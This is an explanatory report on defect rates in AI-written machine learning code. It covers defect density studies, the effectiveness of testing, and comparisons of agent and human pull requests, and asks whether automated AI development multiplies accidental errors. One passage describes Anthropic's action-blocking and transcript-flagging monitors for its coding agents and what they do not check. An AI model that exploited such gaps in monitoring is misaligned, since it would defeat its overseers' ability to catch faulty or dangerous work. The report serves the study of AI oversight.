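# Defect rates in AI-written machine learning code and the risk of automated AI development

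## What is a software defect, and how much of AI development is now done by AI?

A software defect, or bug, is a flaw in code that can make a program do something other than what its authors intended. All large programs contain some. Programmers find many of them in review and testing, users run into others, and a few go unnoticed for years. AI companies depend on a great deal of software to collect data for their models, train them, test them and monitor them in use. AI systems now write most of that software at the leading laboratories and do a growing part of the research. Automated AI development is the further stage at which AI systems do most of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. If AI systems write far more code than people ever did, and some of it is wrong, accidental mistakes could end up in the models that write the next round of code, or in the tests that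 should show whether those models are safe.

### Defects, failures and counts

A software defect is a flaw in the code, whereas a failure occurs when the program runs and does the wrong thing. The following Python function should return the average of a list of scores.

```python
def average_score(scores):
    total = 0
    for s in scores[1:]:
        total += s
    return total / len(scores)
```

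The defect is `scores[1:]`, which means "every score except the first". A programmer might have copied it from code that reads a spreadsheet, where it correctly skips the first row because that row holds the column titles. For the scores 1, 0, 1, 1, the function returns 0.5 instead of the true average, 0.75. For 0, 1, 1, 1, it correctly returns 0.75, because leaving out a zero does not change the total. The defect is present in both runs but causes a failure only in the first.

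The function crashes on an empty list because it tries to divide by zero, and the error message gives the programmer a place to start. The wrong average of 0.5 is harder to notice because it looks like an ordinary score. Defects that give wrong results without a crash or an error message are called silent bugs, and machine learning code is prone to them. A vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can exploit. Suppose the scores arrived as text and the programmer turned them into numbers with Python's `eval` command, which runs whatever text it receives as a program. The code would work on ordinary scores, but anyone able to submit a score could run their own commands on the machine.

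Engineers compare programs by defect density, the number of known defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC). If developers find 90 defects in a 50,000-line program before release and users report another 10 over the following year, its density is 100 divided by 50, or 2 per KLOC. The 10 that users reported are escaped defects, meaning that review and testing missed them. The program's defect removal efficiency, the share of all defects that developers found and removed before release, is 90%.

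These figures count only the defects that somebody has found. If users had sent in 60 reports, the same code would have a density of 3 and a removal efficiency of 60%. A team that stops testing will record a lower defect density. Heavy use also exposes defects, because a million users will try inputs the programmers never considered, whereas a script that one researcher runs once, on a list that happens to begin with a zero, never shows its flaw. A low count can therefore mean good code or little scrutiny, and a comparison between human and AI code is fair only if both had the same scrutiny. Defect rates in AI research code are hard to measure because much of it runs inside one company, for a handful of people, and sometimes only once.

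### How a laboratory makes a model

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters, and training is the process of searching for good values for them. The code and data used to turn a model design into a trained model make up the training pipeline.

Data preparation comes first. Programs download web pages, books and computer code, remove menus and advertisements, delete duplicates, filter out junk and split the remaining text into tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. Other programs set the proportion of each source and remove questions that appear in the tests the laboratory will use later. An overly strict filter can discard half the text in some language without stopping the pipeline.

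In pretraining, the model works through this text and predicts each next token. If the model assigned probability *p* to the token that came next, its error on that token is −log *p*, and the average over all tokens is the loss. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. This rule takes only a few lines of code. Most of the code is needed because the job runs on thousands of chips at once. It divides the model and the data among the chips, synchronizes their results, and saves copies of the model in case a machine breaks down.

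Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, describes the loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a raw pretrained model compresses the information in text. He writes that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A good forecast gives a laboratory some protection against defects in pretraining, since a run that goes badly wrong should drift away from the expected curve. But the loss does not depend on the next stage of training, so it cannot reveal errors introduced there.

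That next stage is reinforcement learning, which, according to Kaplan, teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. The model attempts tasks inside environments, which are small simulated workplaces such as a folder of code with a bug to fix or a web browser with a form to fill in. A grader, which is a program or another model, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have to build each environment, write its grader and seal it off from the rest of the company's systems. If a grader for coding tasks used the faulty averaging function to compute the fraction of tests that an answer passes, the first test would not count, and training would not reward the model for passing it.

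Evaluation code then gives the finished model tasks, extracts its answers and scores them. Some evaluations measure general ability, and others test for dangerous behaviour or dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. After release, other programs serve the model to users and monitor what it does. Safety tooling is the code that tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and monitors them in use.

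Anthropic also monitors its own coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run programs and submit code changes with little supervision. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the company's figures. One monitor checks actions before the agent carries them out. In August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions, or at least 20,000 actions. Another monitor checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer. The blocking monitor checks for dangerous operations, which do not include defects such as a function that skips the first score in a list.

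### How much of the work AI does now

The largest figures come from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. The original appeared in October 2026, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on November 2. According to the amended filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The financial news site 金融界 reported both figures in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

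The first figure is a share of contributions and the second is a volume of code per person. Neither measures quality or how much of the code stayed in use, and a long, clumsy change adds more volume than a short, elegant one. The headline of LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) gives the share as "90% of Claude's code", which is narrower than the filing's wording. A company's codebase also holds its products and internal tools, so the 90% does not show how much of the training pipeline Claude wrote. Securities law makes companies liable for false statements in a registration statement, which is a reason to believe the numbers. But an S-1 is also a sales document, and its cover carries the usual notice that the SEC has not ruled on its accuracy.

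Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, shows how fast this happened. It describes the company's progress toward recursive self-improvement, meaning an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which Anthropic wrote it had not yet reached. By then Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers merged into the production codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The Decoder reported that company leaders put the share at over 90% when they included scripts and experimental code. The June and September percentages may therefore cover different code, which makes the real rise between them hard to determine.

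In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the third-quarter figure is over 45 times. If both figures count the same thing, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in one quarter. But the second-quarter figure was for merged code and the third-quarter figure was for contributions, so some of the increase could come from a change of definition.

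An increase in code does not imply an equal increase in research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* mentions an internal poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated a roughly fourfold gain in output, half the eightfold increase in code. Thomas Kwa, of the research organisation METR, has analysed what the eightfold figure implies, though some of his METR colleagues disagree with his analysis. One step of his reasoning supposes that researchers once spent half their time on code and half on other work, and that every result needs the two in fixed proportion. If coding then took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and produce twice as many results, which would need twice as much code. Under those assumptions, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise means that the proportion has changed and that researchers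 now use much more code for each result, some of it probably for ideas that nobody would have bothered to test before. The amount of code that could contain defects is therefore growing faster than the research it supports.

METR, an outside evaluator, also estimated how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI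 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its assessors found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

The share of code written by AI also does not show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic tried to answer that in September 2026 with an index of how far AI has automated its research and development, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty AI research tasks, drawn from a literature review and brainstorming, and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI systems automate it. At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, and at level 5 it works with no human involvement.

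According to IT之家, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which were the most specific task categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much they used AI, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level of AI involvement. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level of human-AI collaboration, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

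The 26% figure is less certain than the figures for code, because Claude models both gathered the evidence and rated it, and a sample from written records will miss work that left no trace in them. Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators who would monitor metrics of this kind. Still, the gap between 90% and 26% makes sense if people kept choosing and directing most of the work after they stopped writing the code themselves. The gap also matters for catching mistakes, because an engineer who directs an agent step by step has more chances to notice a problem than a supervisor who sees only the result.

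### The argument in four quantities

The case for worrying about accidental error comes down to a multiplication:

expected harm = *N* × *d* × *e* × *h*

Here *N* is the amount of code produced, in KLOC, and *d* is the number of defects per KLOC, including undiscovered ones. The share of defects that escape review and testing is *e*, and *h* is the average harm per escaped defect. If *N* grows 45-fold, the product of *d*, *e* and *h* must fall to 1/45 of its original value for expected harm to stay the same. If AI systems made half as many defects per line as people and better checking halved the share that escapes, expected harm would still rise about elevenfold, unless *h* also fell.

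The example is crude, because the four quantities affect one another. Throwaway scripts increase *N* but lower *h*, because they mostly do little harm. When the same number of human reviewers have more code to check, they give each line less attention, which raises *e* unless AI systems take over the reviewing. The average *h* also combines very different levels of harm. A wrong label on a chart wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while a wrong grader can shape the behaviour of a model that millions of people use. If that model goes on to write code, its faults can raise *d* in the next round.

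The same multiplication also allows for a good outcome. An AI reviewer can read every line, write tests that engineers would not have had time for, and recheck old code that people no longer look at. If *d* and *e* fall faster than *N* grows, a laboratory could produce far more code than it does today and suffer less harm from its defects.

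## Do larger software systems have more defects per line?

Longer programs usually contain more defects in total, but researchers have argued for half a century about whether defect density, the number of defects per thousand lines, rises, falls or stays the same as programs grow. If density rises, a program ten times as long will have more than ten times as many defects, and a forecast that multiplies today's density by the size of future programs will be too low.

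The published results seem to contradict one another, partly because "size" can mean the size of a module or the size of a whole system. A module is a unit of code such as a file, a function or a class (data bundled with the functions that work on it). Most studies compare long and short modules inside one system, and far fewer compare large and small systems. The two comparisons can give different answers. A system of ten million lines may consist entirely of 100-line files, while a small program may be a single file of 5,000 lines.

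### Long and short modules

Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, trace the attempt to predict software quality from measurements back to Akiyama, who in 1971 published a crude regression of a module's defect density on its length, used as a proxy for complexity. Conventional wisdom held that shorter modules had fewer defects per line because a programmer has less to keep in mind.

In 1984 Basili and Perricone found that longer modules had fewer defects per line in a study of 370 modules from a Fortran project. *Module Size Distribution and Defect Density* (Malaiya, 2000) reproduces their data. Modules of up to 50 lines had 16 defects per thousand lines, those between 100 and 150 lines had 12.4, and those above 200 lines had 6.4, even though the longest modules had about ten times as many decision points as the shortest. The last group held only three modules, but defect density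 fell across all five groups. Basili and Perricone suggested that programmers may take more care over long modules, or that testers may miss more of the defects in them. They also suggested that mistakes in the connections between modules tend to be spread evenly across modules regardless of length, so each one adds far more to the defect density of a 30-line module than to that of a 300-line one.

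Withrow then studied 362 modules of a military communications system written in Ada. Defect density fell from 5.4 defects per KLOC in the shortest modules to 1.8 in those of about 160 to 250 lines, then rose to 8.3 in those above 1,000 lines. Hatton (1997), in *Reexamining the fault density component size connection*, likewise concluded that medium-sized components were proportionately more reliable than small or large ones. He proposed that the cause was the limit of short-term memory, which can hold about seven independent pieces of information, according to a blog post on the article by Pipitone (2009). In his model, the number of defects grows logarithmically with module length up to about 200 lines and quadratically after that. Critics called the idea of an ideal module length the Goldilocks conjecture.

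Malaiya gets the same U-shaped curve without any psychology. In his model, the density of a module with *s* lines is

*D*(*s*) = *a*/*s* + *b* + *cs*

The first term covers mistakes that come with having a module, such as a wrong assumption about what another module requires. Each module has the same number of these on average, so larger modules have fewer of them per line. The constant *b* covers mistakes in individual instructions. The last term covers mistakes in how instructions inside the module affect one another, which become more likely as the number of instructions grows. With Malaiya's example values of *a* = 120, *b* = 1.8 and *c* = 0.006, density is lowest, at 3.5 defects per KLOC, when the module has √(*a*/*c*), or about 141, lines. A 20-line module and a 1,000-line module would both have 7.9 defects per KLOC.

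The model also explains some of the disagreement between studies. Basili and Perricone's study had no modules long enough to show the rising half of the curve. Fenton and Ohlsson's later study of a telephone system at Ericsson had almost no modules under 500 lines, so it could not have shown the falling half. But a curve with three adjustable constants will fit many sets of data, so the model's good fit to Withrow's eight groups is weak evidence that the three causes are the right ones.

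### Does the division create the trend?

These studies divided defects by size and then compared the result with size. El-Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, argue that this arithmetic can produce a downward trend by itself. If every file in a system has two defects, whatever its length, a 50-line file has 40 defects per KLOC and a 500-line file has 4.

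They support the argument with a formula from Felix Chayes, a petrologist who wrote about correlations between ratios. If the number of defects and the size of a module are uncorrelated, the correlation between density and size is approximately

*r* ≈ −*μ*₁*σ*₂ / √(*μ*₁²*σ*₂² + *μ*₂²*σ*₁²)

where *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the defect counts, and *μ*₂ and *σ*₂ are those of the sizes. If both quantities vary by the same proportion of their means, *r* is about −0.71, which most researchers would call a strong correlation. El-Emam and colleagues also cite a simulation in which Rosenberg got a negative correlation whatever the relation between size and defects. That cannot hold in general, because they themselves note that the correlation is close to zero when defects grow in proportion to size.

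Malaiya replies that the argument assumes what it is supposed to explain away. If the number of defects does not depend on file length, then defect density is inversely proportional to length, and an inspector will find more defects in 500 lines of short files than in 500 lines of a long file. He is right, but a chart of density looks the same whether short files are more prone to mistakes or developers recorded defects against files almost at random. The chart therefore cannot support a theory about why short files are worse, let alone a recommended length.

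El-Emam and colleagues also tested the other half of the Goldilocks conjecture, that defects multiply once a module passes some critical length. They looked for such a threshold in two C++ systems and one Java system, using four measures of size, and found none. The number of defects rose smoothly with class size.

### A power law for modules

One way around the problem is to model the number of defects directly and estimate how fast it grows with length. In 2008 Koru and colleagues did this for ten open-source products that make up KOffice, an office suite. They took every revision of every class between April 1998 and January 2006 and counted a revision as a defect repair if the programmer's note on it contained "bug", "fix" or "defect". They then fitted a Cox model, a method also used in medical research, to estimate how a class's length affects its risk of a defect repair over time. Syer,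 Nagappan and colleagues reconstructed the analysis in *Replicating and Re-evaluating the Theory of Relative Defect-Proneness*.

The result is a power law:

relative defect-proneness = (*s*/*C*)^*β*

Here *s* is the length of the module and *C* is the length of a reference module. If *β* is 1, a module with twice the code needs repairs twice as often and defect density stays the same. If *β* is above 1, density rises with length, and if it is between 0 and 1, the number of defects rises but density falls. For example, if *β* is 0.6, a 1,000-line module has 10^0.6, or about 4, times as many defects as a 100-line reference module. Since it has ten times as many lines, its density is about 0.4 times as high.

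The estimates for the ten products ranged from 0.41 to 0.84, so a tenfold increase in length meant between 2.6 and 7 times as many repairs. In later work on Mozilla and Eclipse, Koru's group calculated that a company would do better to spend most of its inspection budget on short classes. Spending 80% on 100-line classes and 20% on 1,000-line ones was more than twice as cost-effective as the reverse.

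The power law did not hold for larger projects. Syer and colleagues applied the same method to Chrome, Eclipse, Firefox and NetBeans, which each had roughly 2 to 3.5 million lines, and no single value of *β* fitted any of them. They divided the files by length and traced each repair back to the revision that had introduced the defect. *β* was above 1 for files up to a certain length, which ranged from 35 to 116 lines across the projects, and below 1 for longer files. Defect density was therefore highest in files of moderate length, roughly the reverse of Hatton's finding. The pattern is clear in three of the projects, but the estimate for short NetBeans files, 1.74 with a standard error of 0.69, is too imprecise to rule out a value below 1.

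They also measured time in revisions instead of minutes, so *β* in this analysis describes how the risk that one change introduces a defect varies with file length. In Eclipse files above 148 lines, *β* was only 0.09, so a change to a very long file was hardly riskier than a change to a fairly long one. If programmers change long files more often, the total number of defects in those files can still grow considerably faster with length than this *β* suggests.

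*Defect Patterns and Structural Properties in a Mature Well-Specified Software System* (Hopkins and Hatton, 2008) found evidence that longer routines have more defects per line. It analysed a widely used library of mathematical routines with 266,123 executable lines and an unusually long defect record of about thirty years. The number of defects in a routine of *x* lines grew roughly as *x* log *x*, so density grew roughly as log *x*, and a 1,000-line routine would have 1.5 times the density of a 100-line one. Correlations in the raw data were weak, and the pattern appeared only after Hopkins and Hatton averaged the lengths of routines with the same number of defects. With noisy data, averaging this way makes defects seem to rise more steeply with length than they do, so some of the increase in density may come from the method.

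### The effect of testing effort

Long and short modules may not have received the same scrutiny, which would distort all of these counts. Fenton and Ohlsson's results from two releases of the Ericsson system show how much this can matter. Fenton and Neil report that a module's length did not predict its defect density before or after release. Length gave some indication of the number of defects found before release, but not of the number found afterwards. Almost all the defects found in testing came from modules that had almost no failures in use.

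Fenton and Neil's explanation is that the modules with many recorded defects had probably been tested thoroughly, which removed their defects, while the apparently clean modules had been tested little. They could not confirm this because they had no data on testing effort. If they are right, a high defect density before release can be a good sign. Limited testing could also make long modules look better than they are. If a tester spends an afternoon on each module regardless of length, they will find a smaller share of the defects in the long ones.

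The module studies therefore conflict on whether defect density rises or falls with module length, and they give little reason to expect that splitting code into shorter files or merging it into longer ones would reduce defects. They also provide almost no evidence about the growth of whole systems, because all of these curves predict that density stays unchanged when a system gains modules but keeps the same mix of lengths.

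### Large and small systems

A simple argument for expecting more defects per line in larger systems is that the number of pairs of modules grows faster than the number of modules. A system of 100 modules has 4,950 pairs, and a system of 1,000 has 499,500. If every pair had the same small chance of a mismatch, a system with ten times as many modules would have about a hundred times as many mismatches. Engineers try to prevent this by dividing systems into parts that each depend on only a few others. Large systems also tend to have more users, more testers and stricter procedures. The data on whether the extra connections outweigh the extra care are poor.

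Capers Jones, a consultant who began measuring software quality at IBM in the 1970s, gives the figures that best support the view that defect density rises with size. He counts defects per function point, a unit that measures how much a program does for its users. Analysts calculate it from the program's inputs, outputs, queries and stored files, so the same program has about the same size in any programming language. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, puts the US average at 5 defects per function point, based on more than 13,000 projects. Projects below 1,000 function points had as few as 2, and applications of 10,000 function points had as many as 7.

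The lowest rate Jones observed among small projects was 2 defects per function point and the highest among large ones was 7, so comparing the two gives an upper limit on the increase. At those rates, a project of 1,000 function points would have 2,000 defects and one of 10,000 would have 70,000, which is 35 times the defects for ten times the size. The typical increase must be smaller, but Jones's article does not give the averages needed to calculate it.

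His figures have other weaknesses for this purpose. Of the 5 defects per function point, only 1.75 are coding mistakes. The rest are faults in requirements, designs and documents, and defects that programmers introduce while fixing others. Density per function point can also rise while density per line stays the same, if large systems need more lines per function point. Fenton and Neil add that function point analysis is very hard to do properly. The projects come from a consultant's own collection, so other researchers cannot easily check how he chose them or counted their defects.

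Coverity, a company that sold software for finding defects, measured defects per line of code. Its tool used static analysis, searching code for suspicious patterns without running it. Its 2012 scan covered over 68 million lines of open-source code and 381 million lines of proprietary code. SecurityWeek reported the defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC) by project size.

| Lines in the project | Open source | Proprietary |
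|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 to 499,999 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 500,000 to 1 million | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| Over 1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The largest projects had a higher density than the smallest in both columns, but density did not rise steadily with size in either. Coverity attributed this partly to how projects are run. A small proprietary project may get little attention until it becomes important enough for formal testing, while a growing open-source project gains contributors who hesitate to change code they do not know. Linux, with 7.6 million lines, had a density of 0.59, below the average for open-source projects over a million lines.

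An automatic scan applies the same test to every line, so these figures depend less on how many users or testers a project had. But the tool could find only certain defects, such as memory errors, in three programming languages. It would miss a function that returns the wrong average. The projects were probably not typical, because Coverity's customers and the open-source projects in its programme had chosen to use such a tool and had been fixing the defects it found. Coverity also had an interest in showing that its product worked.

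Two other sources found that density falls as projects grow. In *The Impact of Module Attributes on Project Defect Density*, Shah and Morisio (2012) compared 54 student, open-source and closed-source projects, counting only defects found after release. The small closed-source projects averaged about 12,000 lines and 4.67 defects per KLOC, while the large ones averaged about 437,000 lines and 1.6 defects per KLOC. The large projects had about 36 times as much code but only about 12 times as many known defects. Large projects also had the lowest density among the student and open-source projects. QSM's *Finding Defects Efficiently*, a blog post from a company that advises on software estimates, describes the same trend in 100 business projects.

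Some of that decline may come from dividing by size, as it can for modules. Shah and Morisio suggest that it may also occur because teams take large projects more seriously and test them more rigorously. Rigorous testing before release would leave fewer defects for users to find, even if programmers had made just as many mistakes per line.

In Fenton and Ohlsson's data, defect densities at the same stage of testing or use stayed roughly constant from one major release of the Ericsson system to the next, and systems from similar environments had broadly similar densities. The data come from one company, but they are consistent with the wide scatter in the other sources. Who writes the code and how they check it probably affect defect density more than the number of lines does.

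### How many defects survive testing

Suppose that a program starts with *N* defects and a stage of testing finds a share *e* of them. (Here *N* is a number of defects and not an amount of code, and *e* is the share found and not the share that escapes.) The programmers repair all *eN* defects, but a share *b* of the repairs introduces a new defect. Testing has removed *eN* defects and the repairs have added *beN*, which leaves

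*N* − *eN* + *beN* = *N*(1 − *e*(1 − *b*))

The next stage starts with that number and reduces it in the same way. After several stages,

defects remaining = *N* × product of (1 − *e*(1 − *b*)) over all stages

Jones works through a case of this kind, in which a program of 1,000 function points begins with 5,000 defects and passes through four stages of testing. Unit tests check small pieces of code separately, function tests check whole features, regression tests check that old features still work after a change, and system tests check the complete program. He assumes that 7% of repairs introduce a new defect.

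| Stage | Share found | Remaining, by the formula | Remaining, as Jones printed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | 38% | 3,233 | 2,967 |
| Function test | 40% | 2,030 | 1,780 |
| Regression test | 35% | 1,369 | 1,114 |
| System test | 42% | 835 | 613 |

The formula gives about 835 defects at release, over a third more than Jones's 613. The difference comes from how Jones counts bad repairs. Unit testing finds 1,900 defects, and repairing them introduces 133 new ones, so the remainder should be 5,000 − 1,900 + 133 = 3,233. Jones subtracts the 133 instead of adding it. He does the same at the regression and system tests, and he leaves out the bad repairs at the function test. Even if every repair were perfect, the four stages would leave 701 defects, so 613 is too low.

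His main point, that testing alone removes too few defects, still holds after the correction. In his second case, the program starts with 4,500 defects, only 3.5% of repairs go wrong, and engineers formally inspect the design and code before any testing. The inspection finds 85% of the defects, and the four tests that follow find 42%, 45%, 40% and 47% of those remaining at each step. The formula gives about 91 defects at release (Jones printed 76), roughly a ninth as many as in the first case. Most of the improvement comes from the inspection, which alone cuts the number of defects to less than a fifth of the starting total.

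The formula is probably optimistic, because it assumes that each stage finds its usual share of the defects left by earlier stages, even though the easiest defects are found first. A second inspection by similar people with a similar checklist would find far less than 85% of what the first one missed, since many of those defects would escape again for the same reasons. The shares are also estimates, because nobody knows the true number of defects.

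### What happens when the code grows tenfold

With the same stages and shares, the number of escaped defects is proportional to the number at the start. If Jones's first program were ten times as large and had the same density, it would begin with 50,000 defects and reach its users with about 8,350. If the company then added an inspection that found 85% of these, with 7% of repairs still going wrong, about 1,750 would remain. That is twice as many as in the original small program, so the extra stage would not offset the tenfold increase in code.

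The evidence on systems does not settle whether 50,000 is the right starting number. If known defects grew as slowly as they did among Shah and Morisio's closed-source projects, ten times the code would have about five times as many. Jones's extremes would imply 35 times as many. Coverity's figures are closer to proportional growth, since its largest projects had 1.3 times the defect density of its smallest in proprietary code and 1.9 times in open-source code. Proportional growth is the most reasonable working assumption, though it could plausibly be off by a factor of two in either direction.

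That assumption comes from code written by people, mostly over years, and task size may affect a coding agent's mistakes differently. The assumption also requires checking to keep pace with the code. If large projects had fewer escaped defects per line because they had more testers and users, a laboratory whose code grows much faster than its staff cannot count on the same advantage.

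## Does AI-written code have more bugs and vulnerabilities than human code?

Studies disagree on whether AI systems make mistakes about as often as programmers do. The defect densities in the previous section would apply to a laboratory where AI writes most of the code only if they do. In public software projects, agent-written changes that passed review in 2025 led to about as many known problems as human-written changes did, and fewer by some measures. But on test tasks built around real security holes, leading agents of 2026 usually write working code that leaves the hole open.

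Most comparisons count pull requests, which are proposed code changes submitted for review before a project's maintainers merge them into the main code. A pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved sets of edits, each with a short message about what changed.

### Problems that reviewers find

The clearest figures against AI code come from *Our new report* (2025), in which CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, compared 470 open-source pull requests. The 320 that showed signs of AI co-authorship averaged 10.83 issues each, about 1.7 times the average of 6.45 for the other 150. Logic errors were 75% more common in the AI group, and major and critical issues were 1.4 to 1.7 times as common.

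These issues are review findings, and nobody confirmed that each one was a defect. The widest overall gap, more than threefold, was in readability, and the count also included formatting and inconsistent names. CodeRabbit averaged per pull request instead of per line, so longer pull requests would have more issues even if their code was just as good. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, found a median of 52 changed lines in human pull requests and 96 in those from the coding agent Cursor. If CodeRabbit's two groups differed that much, the AI pull requests would have about 1.8 times as many issues even with equal quality per line. The company also had a commercial reason to find a gap, and its post ends by recommending its own product.

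Many academic studies have examined bugs in AI-written code, but few settle whether it has more bugs than human code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), since extended to June 2026, reviews 126 of them. The studies most often reported functional bugs, where code computes the wrong result or implements the wrong feature, and "stability" bugs, a category that covers crashes and slow code but also poor style. Half of the studies used well-known public datasets such as HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. The survey is therefore a good catalogue of the mistakes models make, but it cannot show how often models make them in working projects or whether programmers would make fewer.

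In one example from the survey, a GPT-3.5 function that should check whether all the keys in a table are lower-case text crashes if a key is a number. Another program, by OpenAI's early Codex model, has a silent bug because it runs normally but returns the wrong count. Gao and colleagues also cite a poll of 34 practitioners and researchers, who found syntax errors the easiest to fix. They had more trouble diagnosing misread instructions and forgotten edge cases, which resemble mistakes people make.

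### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

A stronger test than review comments is to wait until a project repairs a bug and then find out whose change introduced it. Researchers usually do this with SZZ, a method that Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller published in 2005 and that takes its name from their initials. It has four steps:

1. Search the project's history for commits whose messages contain words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash", and treat them as bug fixes.
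2. List the lines that each fix changed or deleted.
3. For each of those lines, look up the earlier commit that last changed it. Version-control software keeps this record.
4. Label that earlier commit bug-inducing, and check whether a person or an agent made it.

Suppose a programmer fixes the averaging function from the start of this report by changing `scores[1:]` to `scores`, in a commit with the message "fix average". If an agent's commit in March was the last to change that line, SZZ labels the March commit bug-inducing.

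The method can go wrong at each step. SZZ would treat a commit with the message "fix typo in comment" as a bug fix and blame a harmless change, but it would miss a repair with the message "update averaging". If someone re-indented the line in May, a simple version of SZZ would blame the May commit. A programmer would probably repair the averaging function's crash on an empty list by adding a check, which changes no existing line, so SZZ would have nothing to trace. SZZ also doesn't count bugs that nobody has fixed.

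*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 merged human ones from the same Python projects, using SZZ, an algorithm that traces bug fixes back to the commits that likely introduced the bugs. The study divided the time between each project's first and latest agent pull request into four quarters. In every quarter, agent pull requests were less likely than human ones to contain a bug-inducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter (*p* = 0.021), and was negligible in size there.

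The study's SZZ program is not very accurate. In an earlier test, it found 67% of the commits that introduced bugs, and only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced one. Errors like these make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 human changes introduce a bug. The program would flag 172 changes, 67 that introduced bugs and 105 that were harmless. If 150 of 1,000 agent changes introduced a bug and the program flagged harmless changes just as often, it would flag about 200. Agents would be introducing 50% more bugs, but the measured rates would be 17% for humans and 20% for agents. With about 570 pull requests per group in an average quarter, a gap of that size would usually not reach statistical significance. The study is good evidence against a large difference, but it could have missed a moderate one in either direction.

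The share of agent pull requests that introduced bugs also fell between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents had improved or that reviewers had learned the agents' weaknesses. But data collection ended on November 20, 2025, so users had less time to run into bugs in the later pull requests, which would lower the measured share even if nothing had improved.

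Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, used a coarser version of SZZ in a census of more than 180 million code repositories. For each bug fix by a human, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. Claude Code had made that commit 0.33 times as often as its share of all commits would predict. The ratios for the agents OpenHands and Aider were 0.38 and 0.56.

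The method leaves out every bug that an agent repaired, so this evidence in favour of the agents is weaker than it looks. About 55% of Claude Code's commits had messages that suggested a bug fix, against 42% of human commits in the same projects. If a developer has Claude write a file and later repair it, the repair does not count, and the human repairs that do count will tend to be in files that people maintain. Khosravani and Mockus checked their shortcut against ordinary SZZ on 357 cases and found 99% agreement on whether a human or an AI had introduced the bug. That figure is weaker support for the shortcut than it seems, because one method attributed the bug to an AI in only about seven of those cases and the other in about four.

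### Reverts, breaking changes and rewritten lines

Another approach is to count how often developers completely undo, or revert, a change. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests, out of a collection of 37,623, for 90 days. Khosravani and Mockus counted reverted commits.

| Agent | Agent changes reverted | Human changes reverted | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
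| Claude Code | 10.5% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Devin | 14.5% | 11.5% | Kraishan |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | Khosravani and Mockus |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | Khosravani and Mockus |

An average for "AI code" hides differences between agents. Developers reverted changes by Devin and OpenHands more often than human changes, and changes by Codex and Aider much less often. In Kraishan's data, only Codex and Devin differed significantly from humans, and they differed more from each other than agents as a whole differed from humans.

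The human rate is at least seven times as high in one study as in the other, so the two cannot be measuring the same thing. Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and searched its later commits for messages that looked like reverts. As he describes it, this search would also count commits that undid someone else's edit to that file, which would raise the rate for busy files. Comparing agents with humans within each study is safer, but it still assumes that both work on equally busy files.

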